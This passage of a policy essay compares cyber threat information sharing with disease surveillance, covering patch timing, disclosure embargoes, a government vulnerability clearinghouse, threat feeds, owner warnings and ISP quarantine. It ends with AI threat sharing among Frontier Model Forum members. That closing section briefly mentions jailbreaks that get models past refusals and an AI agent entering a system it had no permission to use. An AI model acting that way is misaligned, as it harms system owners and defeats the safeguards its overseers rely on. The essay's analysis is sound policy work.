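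Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the patch alone, by comparing the old and new versions of a program. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues automated this for five Microsoft patches. Their system usually produced an attack within minutes, though it worked for only some kinds of flaw. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers can now use AI to write attack code within minutes of a flaw's discovery.

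The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) puts the interval at seconds for advanced models such as Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, because they can write the exploit while finding the flaw. This commentary is about how fast a model can produce code, but criminals must still find vulnerable machines and get something of value from them.

Mandiant estimated that exploitation began an average of 63 days after a patch in 2018 and 2019, and five days after in 2023. In March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said that exploitation was beginning an average of seven days before a patch.

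An average below zero means that attackers often knew about a flaw before the manufacturer had a patch. They did not learn of those flaws from the patches, so withholding the patches would not have stopped them. The average also covers only the small share of published flaws that attackers are known to have used. Although it is a good reason to patch quickly, it does not reliably predict how soon criminals will use any particular flaw.

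More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell AI models or security services, but the shorter intervals support their advice to hurry.

### Ten days and one day

Suppose that 10,000 firms each have one remote-access device with the same flaw. The manufacturer releases a patch, and half of the owners who have not yet installed it do so every *h* days. The number of devices still exposed after *t* days is

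10,000 × 2^(−t/h)

If *h* is ten days, 5,000 devices remain exposed when an exploit arrives ten days after the patch, and 9,330 remain exposed when it arrives one day after.

Attackers will not reach all of these devices at once. Suppose they break into the unpatched ones at a rate *k* of 5% a day, while owners patch at a rate *p* equal to ln 2/*h*, or 6.9% a day. Of the devices exposed when the exploit arrives, attackers will eventually get into a share of

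k / (k + p)

or about 42%. The rest of the owners will patch in time.

| Time for half the owners to patch | Exposed when exploit arrives on day ten | Later broken into | Exposed when exploit arrives on day one | Later broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 5,000 | 2,100 | 9,330 | 3,910 |
| Five days | 2,500 | 660 | 8,710 | 2,310 |
| One day | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 340 |

If owners patch slowly, an exploit that arrives on day one instead of day ten nearly doubles the number of victims. Patching in five days instead of ten hardly reduces the number exposed on day one, but it prevents about two-fifths of the later break-ins. If exploits arrived ten times sooner, owners would have to patch ten times faster to keep the number exposed at 5,000.

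If attackers have the exploit a week before the patch, they will break into about 3,000 devices before any owner can install it. The model also leaves out owners who never patch. Schneider and colleagues say owners delay because installing a patch interrupts work and the system may behave differently afterwards.

### Releasing information in stages

Defenders can limit what attackers learn by controlling who gets the information and when. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to prepare a patch. The manufacturer then publishes the patch with a short description, and full technical details may follow.

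Most finders set a deadline, because otherwise a manufacturer could leave the flaw unrepaired forever. CERT/CC, the response team at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the manufacturer meets that deadline, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to patch. When attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the manufacturer only seven days.

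When a flaw affects many manufacturers, they may agree to an embargo, under which none of them discloses it before a set date. Researchers told Intel and other chip companies about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, whose developers work in public, and the news came out six days early. Intel had not told US-CERT, the national response team, which learned of the flaws from public reports.

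The traffic light protocol applies similar limits to individual messages. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the current version:

| Marking | Who may receive the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| Amber and strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know |
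| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A security company that receives an amber alert can pass it to its client, the furniture maker, but cannot post it on its blog. The markings have no legal force of their own, but they work because people who ignore them may stop receiving messages.

Large groups are bad at keeping secrets. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a message before a patch is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 10% with 100. With 7,000, the size of the financial services ISAC in 2017, a leak is almost certain. Even carefully chosen recipients may leak. Microsoft gives selected security vendors details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so their products can detect attacks from the first day. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from the programme for breaking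 its confidentiality agreement.

### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including those that companies find with AI. The government launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, and participation is voluntary. According to the White House (2026), it will help agencies and companies avoid scanning the same software twice, decide which flaws are most urgent, and tell defenders how to deal with them. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War are involved. The announcement describes the system's speed and scale as unprecedented but gives no figures for flaws received or patched.

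Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, sees a need for such a service. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she writes that AI now produces reports faster than people can check them and fix the flaws, and that many volunteers who maintain free software are overwhelmed. A clearinghouse could remove duplicates and send one usable report to everyone affected. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, held a forum in July where participants also described growing pressure on the people who handle reports.

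Slow repairs make secrecy harder. Moussouris cites Anthropic's public figures, which showed that manufacturers and maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws the company had reported. If a clearinghouse receives 100 serious flaws a week and each takes eight weeks to repair, it will hold about 800 unpatched flaws at any time, or 2,600 if repairs take half a year.

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that such a collection would be a "juicy target" because an intruder could learn of flaws in more than a thousand software projects from one place. Agencies have not always protected their own secrets. She notes that keys to some of CISA's cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months.

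Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, a system that CERT/CC runs. Moussouris doubts that the team has enough analysts, and reports could wait there for weeks or months. She also points out that only participants will coordinate their scanning, while other researchers will keep looking wherever they want and report directly to manufacturers.

Other experts question whether the country needs Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that industry was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software security company Chainguard had all started similar projects within a few months. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thinks checking whether reports are genuine has become less of a problem as people have learned to use the new models,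 though Moussouris had written a month earlier that people still did most of the checking. Lorenc still sees an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

Gold Eagle seems likely to collect more secret information than that role requires. The clearinghouse could record which product has a flaw, how serious it is and who is repairing it, and leave the exploit with the manufacturer, much as the CDC leaves patients' names with the states. Its staff would be less able to check a flaw themselves, but an intruder would find much less to steal.

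Companies may hesitate to take part for the same legal reasons that discourage them from reporting incidents. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over flaws it submitted. The programme is new, so the experts' doubts are forecasts. Moussouris recommends recording current repair times, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether Gold Eagle made a difference.

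### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is little use if replacing the affected technology takes years. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

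The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single manufacturer can release a patch. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say it relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Defenders can therefore start switching without knowing what the weaknesses are, which is a strong argument for publishing the advice and withholding the details.

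Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. On 30 November the company published work on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten current systems.

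The sparse official statements about the secret findings caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed but could not give details. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds, were at risk. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said there was no immediate threat.

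Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people online, lacking information, made increasingly alarming guesses, including that banks were days from being exposed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A clearer first statement that separated the lattice work from the secret findings would have prevented some of this alarm without helping an attacker.

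Capable attackers can learn from even a vague public warning that cryptography people are using has a weakness, and they get a hint about where to look. They still have to find it, and that delay matters because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, as the NSA points out in its notice. Moving to new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, but keeping the method of attack secret may protect them for a while.

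In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that researchers should take care over releasing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. In July, fellow cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since organisations are still choosing and testing replacements for the current ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

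Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies that cite her have an interest in continuing their research. Her argument does not rely on those interests, but its strength depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Outsiders have often been slow to find ordinary software flaws that others keep secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a collection of secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. That figure predates the current AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within a few months. They have not said whether these were the same ones, but it would be unwise to expect the secret to last for years.

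Her distinction between research and disclosure also leaves open who should decide what to publish. In the H5N1 dispute, outside scientists on an advisory board could read the papers and argue about them. In December 2026, the companies decided in consultation with the government, and most cryptographers could not check the assurance that there was no immediate threat. A small panel of independent cryptographers could examine the findings without making them public.

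Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations need to be able to replace any algorithm quickly, instead of relying on one to remain safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the deadline for their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The furniture maker's two IT staff cannot redesign the encryption in the products they use, so they will have to wait for the makers of their browsers, email and remote-access equipment to switch, and then install the updates.

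## Turning reports into protection

A warning protects the furniture maker only once someone there installs the patch, changes the password or blocks the address. The sixth premise is that a centre can turn reports into actions like these. In disease control, reports lead to protective action fairly often, largely because American health agencies have many resources besides data.

### What makes the CDC's data useful

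The CDC's laboratories identify germs that local laboratories cannot, and they supply states with tests and reference samples. A state that can't cope with an outbreak can ask the agency for investigators, often from the Epidemic Intelligence Service, who work under the state's direction. CDC grants pay for many of the staff and machines in state and local departments. The agency also buys vaccines for roughly half of American children, so a doctor who reads an alert about measles usually has the vaccine on hand. Health departments also have the legal power to close a restaurant or keep an exposed child out of school.

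PulseNet, a network of public laboratories that the CDC set up in 1996, combines several of these resources. State laboratories analyse the DNA of food-poisoning bacteria from patients and compare the results nationally. If patients in five states have the same strain, investigators ask what they ate, and the manufacturer can recall the food. In 2016 Robert Scharff and colleagues estimated that the network prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year because food companies take more care when officials can trace an outbreak to them. They estimated that faster recalls prevent roughly 20,000 more. The larger figure comes from a statistical model and is uncertain, but the recalls alone would save about $37 million a year, five times what the network costs public health agencies.

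Cybersecurity has good laboratories too, though most belong to security vendors and incident response companies. The FBI and CISA can send investigators to a victim, but most victims hire a private company. Congress set aside $1 billion over four years, starting in 2022, to improve security in state and local governments, but private businesses could not apply for it.

Legal power is the largest gap. CISA can order federal civilian agencies, but not private companies, to patch a flaw by a set date. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider for the name of a customer whose critical infrastructure equipment has a known flaw. This lets CISA warn the owner, who does not have to act on the warning.

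The closest equivalent of a vaccine is a patch, which manufacturers usually give away. But the furniture maker lacks a skilled person with time to install it, and no federal programme supplies one.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's main attempt at sharing on a large scale is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free exchange that began in 2016 under the 2015 Act. Participants' computers send and receive threat indicators without anyone having to read an email. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the department's inspector general, gives the following figures, in which "indicators" include some defensive measures:

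| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* attributes the withdrawal to security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a single cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The company added more than 4 million indicators to each collection, and if these were the same indicators, the annual total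 counts them twice.

The inspector general blamed the fall in participants on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. This is plausible but incomplete, because half the participants left in 2021 alone, and weak recruitment would not make so many leave at once. Legal fears probably don't explain the departures, since the 2015 Act was in force throughout, and the recent staff cuts at CISA came too late to have caused them. In their interviews, Sedenberg and Dempsey heard complaints that the technical connection to AIS was hard to set up. They concluded that companies told the government relatively little, and that what the government sent back was out of date or hard to act on.

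Even in its best years, AIS had a problem with quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that a review of 2019 and 2020 found rising participation and volume, but the information was not always good enough to identify or stop a threat. An indicator might be just an address, without saying who had used it or for what. A bank that receives a million of these a month has to decide which ones an analyst should examine.

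Nobody has published a count of the attacks that AIS stopped. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff asked 135 current and former participants for their views, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. The ten said AIS was useful, but organisations that found it useless had less reason to answer. AIS costs about $1 million a month, or $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That overstates the cost per user, because some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators to their members. Still, AIS costs more than PulseNet cost public health agencies, and there is no comparable estimate of its benefit.

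Other federal channels have had mixed results. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews from seven inspectors general, found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. But the reviews mostly checked whether agencies had suitable procedures, protected personal information and sent indicators to the right people. The Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators, and in May 2024 it launched its own feed for financial institutions. In December 2023 CISA closed the programme that gave classified indicators to AT&T, Verizon and a few others, because it had decided that these cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted".

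### How much threat feeds cover

If a government exchange offers too little, a firm can use other feeds, some free and some very expensive. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 paper by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of hostile internet addresses and eight of malware fingerprints. The researchers downloaded the feeds every hour from December 2017 to July 2018 and measured how much they overlapped, how accurate and fast they were, and how much they missed.

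The feeds overlapped little. For botnets, malware servers, spam and attempts to exploit flaws, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. For machines scanning the internet for targets, the figure was 73%.

Scanning also gave the researchers a way to check coverage. They used a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million internet addresses with almost no computers behind them, so most of the traffic it receives is unsolicited. In three months the telescope recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses. All the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Among machines that scanned more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

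A feed can miss most scanners and still be useful, since many scanners look for flaws that any careful firm fixed years ago. Wrongly listing harmless addresses may matter more. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing, and a firm that automatically blocked everything on those lists would have cut its staff off from ordinary websites. This is one reason a sensible IT manager might load a feed into the security software but not use it to block traffic.

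Even expensive feeds can overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, of a kind that costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The researchers got access to both when one member of the team worked as an intern at a customer. Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers, so the researchers could compare the indicators each vendor listed for the same group. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. The slower vendor listed shared indicators about a month after the faster one, although this figure rests on only 44 indicators.

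Under the capture-recapture formula, such a small overlap could mean that vendors miss most of the addresses attackers use. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 of a group's addresses, with 50 on both lists. The estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 50, or 20,000, and the two lists together contain less than a tenth of them. The true total is probably lower, because vendors watch different customers in different countries and so have fewer matches than chance would produce. Vendors also use different names for the same attackers, and the researchers may have matched some groups wrongly. Even so, a customer of either service would be unwise to assume that an address is safe because it isn't on the list.

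Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence, and only three of them mentioned price. The interviewees valued short, well-chosen lists of indicators because these produced fewer false alarms, and they used the vendors' written reports to understand who might attack them and to brief managers. One head of security operations said a paid source had "negative value" because checking its alarms wasted so much time. The interviewees worked mainly for large organisations such as banks, and all of their employers had staff to read the intelligence they bought. If analysts' time is scarce even at a bank that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on feeds, more indicators will do little for a firm with two IT staff.

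### A free list from 4,000 volunteers

In March 2020 a security specialist at the company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect information on criminals exploiting the pandemic. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months, and anyone could use its list of malicious websites for free. The coalition came close to the open clearinghouse that some proponents of a cyber CDC have in mind, except that no government ran it. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) joined the coalition to study it for their paper *Helping hands*.

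Only 47 of the 738 people in the group for submitting indicators sent any, and ten of them accounted for 90% of the submissions. Most of the final list came from security companies.

The coalition's checks also removed much of the new information. It ran each website through VirusTotal, a service that combines results from 84 security scanners, and automatically published those that at least ten scanners had flagged. Volunteers were supposed to check less certain cases by hand, but they probably could not keep up. Only about 5% of the sites that members submitted reached the list. A site that ten scanners flag is probably malicious, but it is also already known. Texas health officials avoid this problem by acting on suspected measles cases, whereas the coalition in effect published only confirmed threats.

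Others had acted on 58.4% of the listed sites before the coalition did, for example by taking the site down or adding it to the warnings that web browsers show. The list was ahead of existing defences for the other 41.6%. For sites whose names referred to the pandemic, it was ahead in 74.9% of cases, but these made up only a few per cent of the list.

The most encouraging result came from Quad9, a free service that looks up website addresses for computers and refuses to connect them to malicious sites. At one point before it began using the coalition's list in May 2020, it was blocking only about 30% of the listed sites. Afterwards it blocked almost all of them, which protected its users from more sites without requiring them to read an advisory or change a setting. It is less clear how much harm this prevented, because 71% of a sample of 250 sites were already unavailable when the researchers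 visited them within four hours of listing.

These studies use data from 2013 to 2020, so the exact percentages may not hold for current feeds. The pattern was fairly stable at the time, since Li and colleagues found similarly little overlap in 2016 and 2018.

### What owners do when someone warns them

A warning about a particular machine should be more useful than a list of a million addresses, because the owner doesn't have to work out whether it applies. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials, like those used for drugs, by warning some owners and not others.

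The Heartbleed flaw, which became public on 7 April 2014, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. A patch was available at once, and newspapers around the world covered the story. Three weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet and still found many unpatched servers. They emailed half of the administrators they could identify, and about a week later emailed the other half, who had served as a control group. By then, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the control group.

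The warning therefore got about 13 more administrators in every hundred to act, which is a good result for an email. But about 60% of those who received it had done nothing after a week. The emails also came late, because attackers had begun to exploit the flaw within a day of the announcement.

Frank Li and colleagues tried to improve on this in 2016 with warnings about other flaws, including industrial equipment being left open to anyone on the internet. They varied who received the message and how much it explained. Detailed messages sent to the network's own contact worked best, leading an extra 11% to act compared with a control group. Most recipients did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and reminders made no difference.

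The researchers who had counted the Conficker worm's victims made their internet addresses available to internet providers and national response teams. Several countries set up centres to help people clean their computers. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten compared more than 60 countries and found that these centres had made no visible difference. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had cut off the worm's creators. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers that ran Windows XP.

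Conficker may be an unfairly hard test, because its creators had abandoned it and an internet provider with a limited budget for helping customers could reasonably have put other infections first. But the data had been available for years, and better reporting would not have cleaned the infected machines.

### Warnings before the ransomware starts

CISA has two warning programmes that people often confuse. One looks for equipment with flaws that ransomware groups are known to use. Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023) explains that a notice gives the device's manufacturer, model and internet address, and tells the owner how to fix the flaw. The recipient can check that the sender works for CISA, which matters because an unexpected email about a security problem looks a lot like a fraud.

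CISA sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023 and later found that owners had patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49%. Some owners would have done so anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of administrators patched within about a week without any message from the researchers.

The other programme deals with intruders who are already inside. *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, published in 2023 by Clayton Romans of CISA, describes how it works. Ransomware groups often wait hours or days between breaking in and encrypting files. Security researchers, internet infrastructure companies and threat intelligence firms sometimes see signs of a break-in and tell CISA, whose regional staff contact the victim and explain what to do. More than 60 organisations were warned in the first months of 2023, and CISA confirmed that many of them removed the intruders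 in time.

This is the closest American cyber defence comes to a health department's response to a measles case. A third party makes the report, so the victim has no reason to hide it. An official then calls a particular organisation to warn it of a specific danger while there is still time to act.

By the summer of 2025, CISA had sent more than 4,300 warnings, which had potentially prevented $9 billion in damage, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. That is about $2.1 million per warning, including those that arrived too late or that the victim ignored. The figure would be right only if most warnings stopped attacks that would have been very expensive. CISA could make a better estimate, without withholding warnings from anyone, by comparing the losses of victims it reached within a few hours with those of similar victims it reached too late.

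The programme also relied heavily on one person. Cybersecurity Dive reported that David Stern, who had led it, resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security told him to move to an emergency management job in Boston or leave. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

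### Failure to share and failure to act

Most American policy since 1998 has assumed that defenders lack information, which is only sometimes true. Customers of SolarWinds could not have looked for the tampered update before FireEye announced it. But the furniture maker had access to a patch and a public warning ten days before the attack. Subscribing to AIS and both of the commercial services that Bouwman and colleagues studied would not have given its two IT staff, who were busy with other work, more time to install the patch.

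An example shows how the two kinds of failure combine. Suppose that ransomware groups break into 1,000 firms in a year, and that:

- someone tells CISA about 20% of the intrusions before the files are encrypted
- CISA reaches the right person in time in 50% of those cases
- 60% of the people it reaches manage to remove the intruders

CISA would then save 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 60 firms. If it received twice as many tips, it would save 120. It would also save 120 with no extra tips if it reached 75% of the firms in time and 80% of those removed the intruders. Doing both would save 240.

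A reporting law affects only the first of these percentages. It might lower the others if the same few officials have to read many more reports. To raise the second, CISA needs staff to make phone calls and an up-to-date list of whom to call. The third depends on whether a firm has someone who can deal with an intruder at short notice, or can afford to hire a company that does.

Owners also have sensible reasons for not acting. A hospital may be unable to restart a machine that is monitoring patients, and the owner of a computer infected with Conficker may never have noticed any harm. More information will not change the hospital's decision, and it may confirm the computer owner's decision to do nothing. Where an infection mainly hurts strangers, public health officials would consider compelling the owner to act.

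### Quarantine by internet providers

Some internet providers do use compulsion by putting infected customers in a "walled garden", where they can reach only a few websites and a page that explains the problem. In 2019 Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested this at a medium-sized provider, on customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. This malware takes over cameras, video recorders and routers, often by trying their default passwords. Some customers were put in the walled garden, others received only an email, and a control group was not notified. The research covered 220 infected customers in total.

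The emails made no observable difference. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers no longer had the infection. But it also disappeared from between 58% and 74% of devices in the control group and on two other networks where nobody received a warning, probably in part because Mirai does not survive a restart. Quarantine therefore helped 18 to 34 of every 100 customers and cleared most of the infections that would otherwise have lasted.

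| Warning | Owners who fixed the problem | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed email | 39.5% in about a week | 26.8% |
| Mirai email | No observable effect | 58% to 74% in 14 days |
| Mirai quarantine | 92% in 14 days | 58% to 74% |
| CISA notice of a vulnerable device | 49% | Unknown |
| CISA warning of an intruder | "Many" of the first 60 | Unknown |

Many customers cleaned their devices without understanding what was wrong. Some ran antivirus software on a laptop when the infection was in a camera. They may have restarted the camera as well, or they may have tried several things to get out of the walled garden until one worked. A household that loses internet access wants it back the same evening, so it is less likely to ignore the problem than if it had only received an email.

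Health officials would call this isolation, which separates people who are ill, and keep "quarantine" for those who have been exposed and may not be ill. A camera with Mirai resembles a measles patient in that it harms strangers, and in both cases the restriction ends when the danger does. The comparison is much weaker for ransomware, because the intruders in the furniture maker's network mainly endanger the firm itself. Disconnecting the firm against its will would be more like forcing a patient to accept treatment for a broken leg.

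Disconnection can also hurt people who have no infected device. A provider that disconnects a home over one infected camera cuts off the whole family, along with any telephone or medical alarm that uses the same line. Scott Charney gave up his version of the idea partly because people may need their connection in an emergency. Keeping essential services open inside the walled garden reduces this risk but does not remove it. The provider also has to be right about the infection, and a list that contains GitHub's address is not good enough evidence to disconnect anyone.

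A provider usually acts under its contract with the customer. The European Union's rules on open internet access let providers block traffic to protect the security of their networks and customers' equipment, but only for as long as necessary. Governments seldom order providers to act, but since 2021 Germany has let its federal cybersecurity agency instruct large telecommunications companies to send cleaning commands to infected devices. In the United States, CISA has no power to disconnect a private company.

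People in medical quarantine have better rights of appeal. Under federal rules, the CDC must put its order in writing, reconsider it within 72 hours and arrange a medical review if the person asks for one. Courts can also overrule officials. In October 2014, Maine tried to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone but had no symptoms. A judge let her move freely as long as she accepted daily monitoring.

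A customer in a walled garden normally has to appeal to the company that put them there. The provider in the Mirai study instead let customers release themselves the first two times, and required them to contact staff only after that. In an earlier study of 1,208 of its customers, mostly with infected computers, Çetin and colleagues found that about two-thirds used this option. Of those, 71% had actually removed the infection during their first quarantine. Self-release therefore let out fewer infected customers than the provider might have feared, and it protected those quarantined by mistake. A business that loses thousands of dollars an hour while disconnected would need something stronger, such as an independent person who could restore the connection the same day.

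American courts have approved a different kind of compulsion. In April 2021 a judge in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of computers that ran Microsoft's email software and delete a tool that hackers had left there. The FBI did not ask the owners first, and it tried to tell them afterwards. The owners kept their internet connections, and the hackers lost one way in. But the FBI did not patch the software, so an owner who did nothing remained exposed. Owners also could not object beforehand, although a judge had reviewed the plan, a safeguard that a customer in a walled garden cannot expect.

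Manufacturers can prevent much of this by acting before devices are infected. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of connected consumer devices with easily guessed default passwords, which removes Mirai's usual means of infecting them. From December 2027, a European law is due to require many products to install security updates automatically by default. The furniture maker's two IT staff would have benefited more from a self-updating remote-access device than from any of the feeds. But automatic updates have risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines, so an organisation may have good reason to spend a day testing an update before installing it.

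## Applying the model to threats involving AI systems

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can repair the model for every customer at once, and customers don't have to install anything. It can also search its records of what customers asked the model to do, so it may notice an attacker before any victim does. But the company may be the only one with those records, and its own model may have caused the harm.

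### What developers could share

Companies and officials who want to share threat information about AI have four main kinds in mind.

| Information | Example | Closest cyber equivalent | Who may learn of it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way round a model's safeguards, or "jailbreak" | Wording that gets a model to answer a question it should refuse | Vulnerability | Users, researchers or the developer |
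| Misuse by identified attackers | The accounts a criminal group uses to write ransomware | Threat indicator | The developer |
| A dangerous capability | Test results suggesting that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | None | The developer or its testers |
| An incident caused by an AI agent | An agent enters a system it had no permission to use | Incident report | The developer, its customer or the victim |

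A dangerous capability in an AI model has no close equivalent in cybersecurity, because the model may be working as designed and there may have been no attack. Other people mainly need time to prepare for it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously. Incidents caused by agents have no category of their own, but members could share the flaws these incidents reveal.

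By contract, members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models and detecting attackers. This gives a company some assurance that a rival won't use its reports to build a better product.

In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many reports members had shared or how many flaws they had fixed. By contrast, CISA published enough about its automated exchange for an inspector general to criticise it. The six companies in the Forum have large security teams and can probably make better use of what they receive than most participants in CISA's exchange, but outsiders cannot check this. The Forum plans to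 try sharing with other AI developers. It also plans to give some tools to a wider group, but not to publish them, because they could help attackers.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous among companies, researchers and governments, and aims to prevent harm. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. In slides for a government workshop that month, the Forum added that it had no part in mandatory reporting.

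The paper warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and that requiring reports does not create the capacity to act on them. It also says that companies should not have to identify the cause of an incident by an early deadline, because they may not know it yet. The Forum's members would have to obey any new rules, so they have an interest in narrow ones. Still, the warning about capacity fits the record of American cyber programmes well. The EU's NIS2 directive solves the deadline problem by letting firms report in stages.

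The paper is less convincing when it describes reports as typically going one way, from industry to the authorities. Disease surveillance, as Langmuir defined it, includes sending the results back to those who reported. A developer that reports a new way of tricking AI agents would want to know whether other developers had seen it too.

### Where AI proposals look for a model

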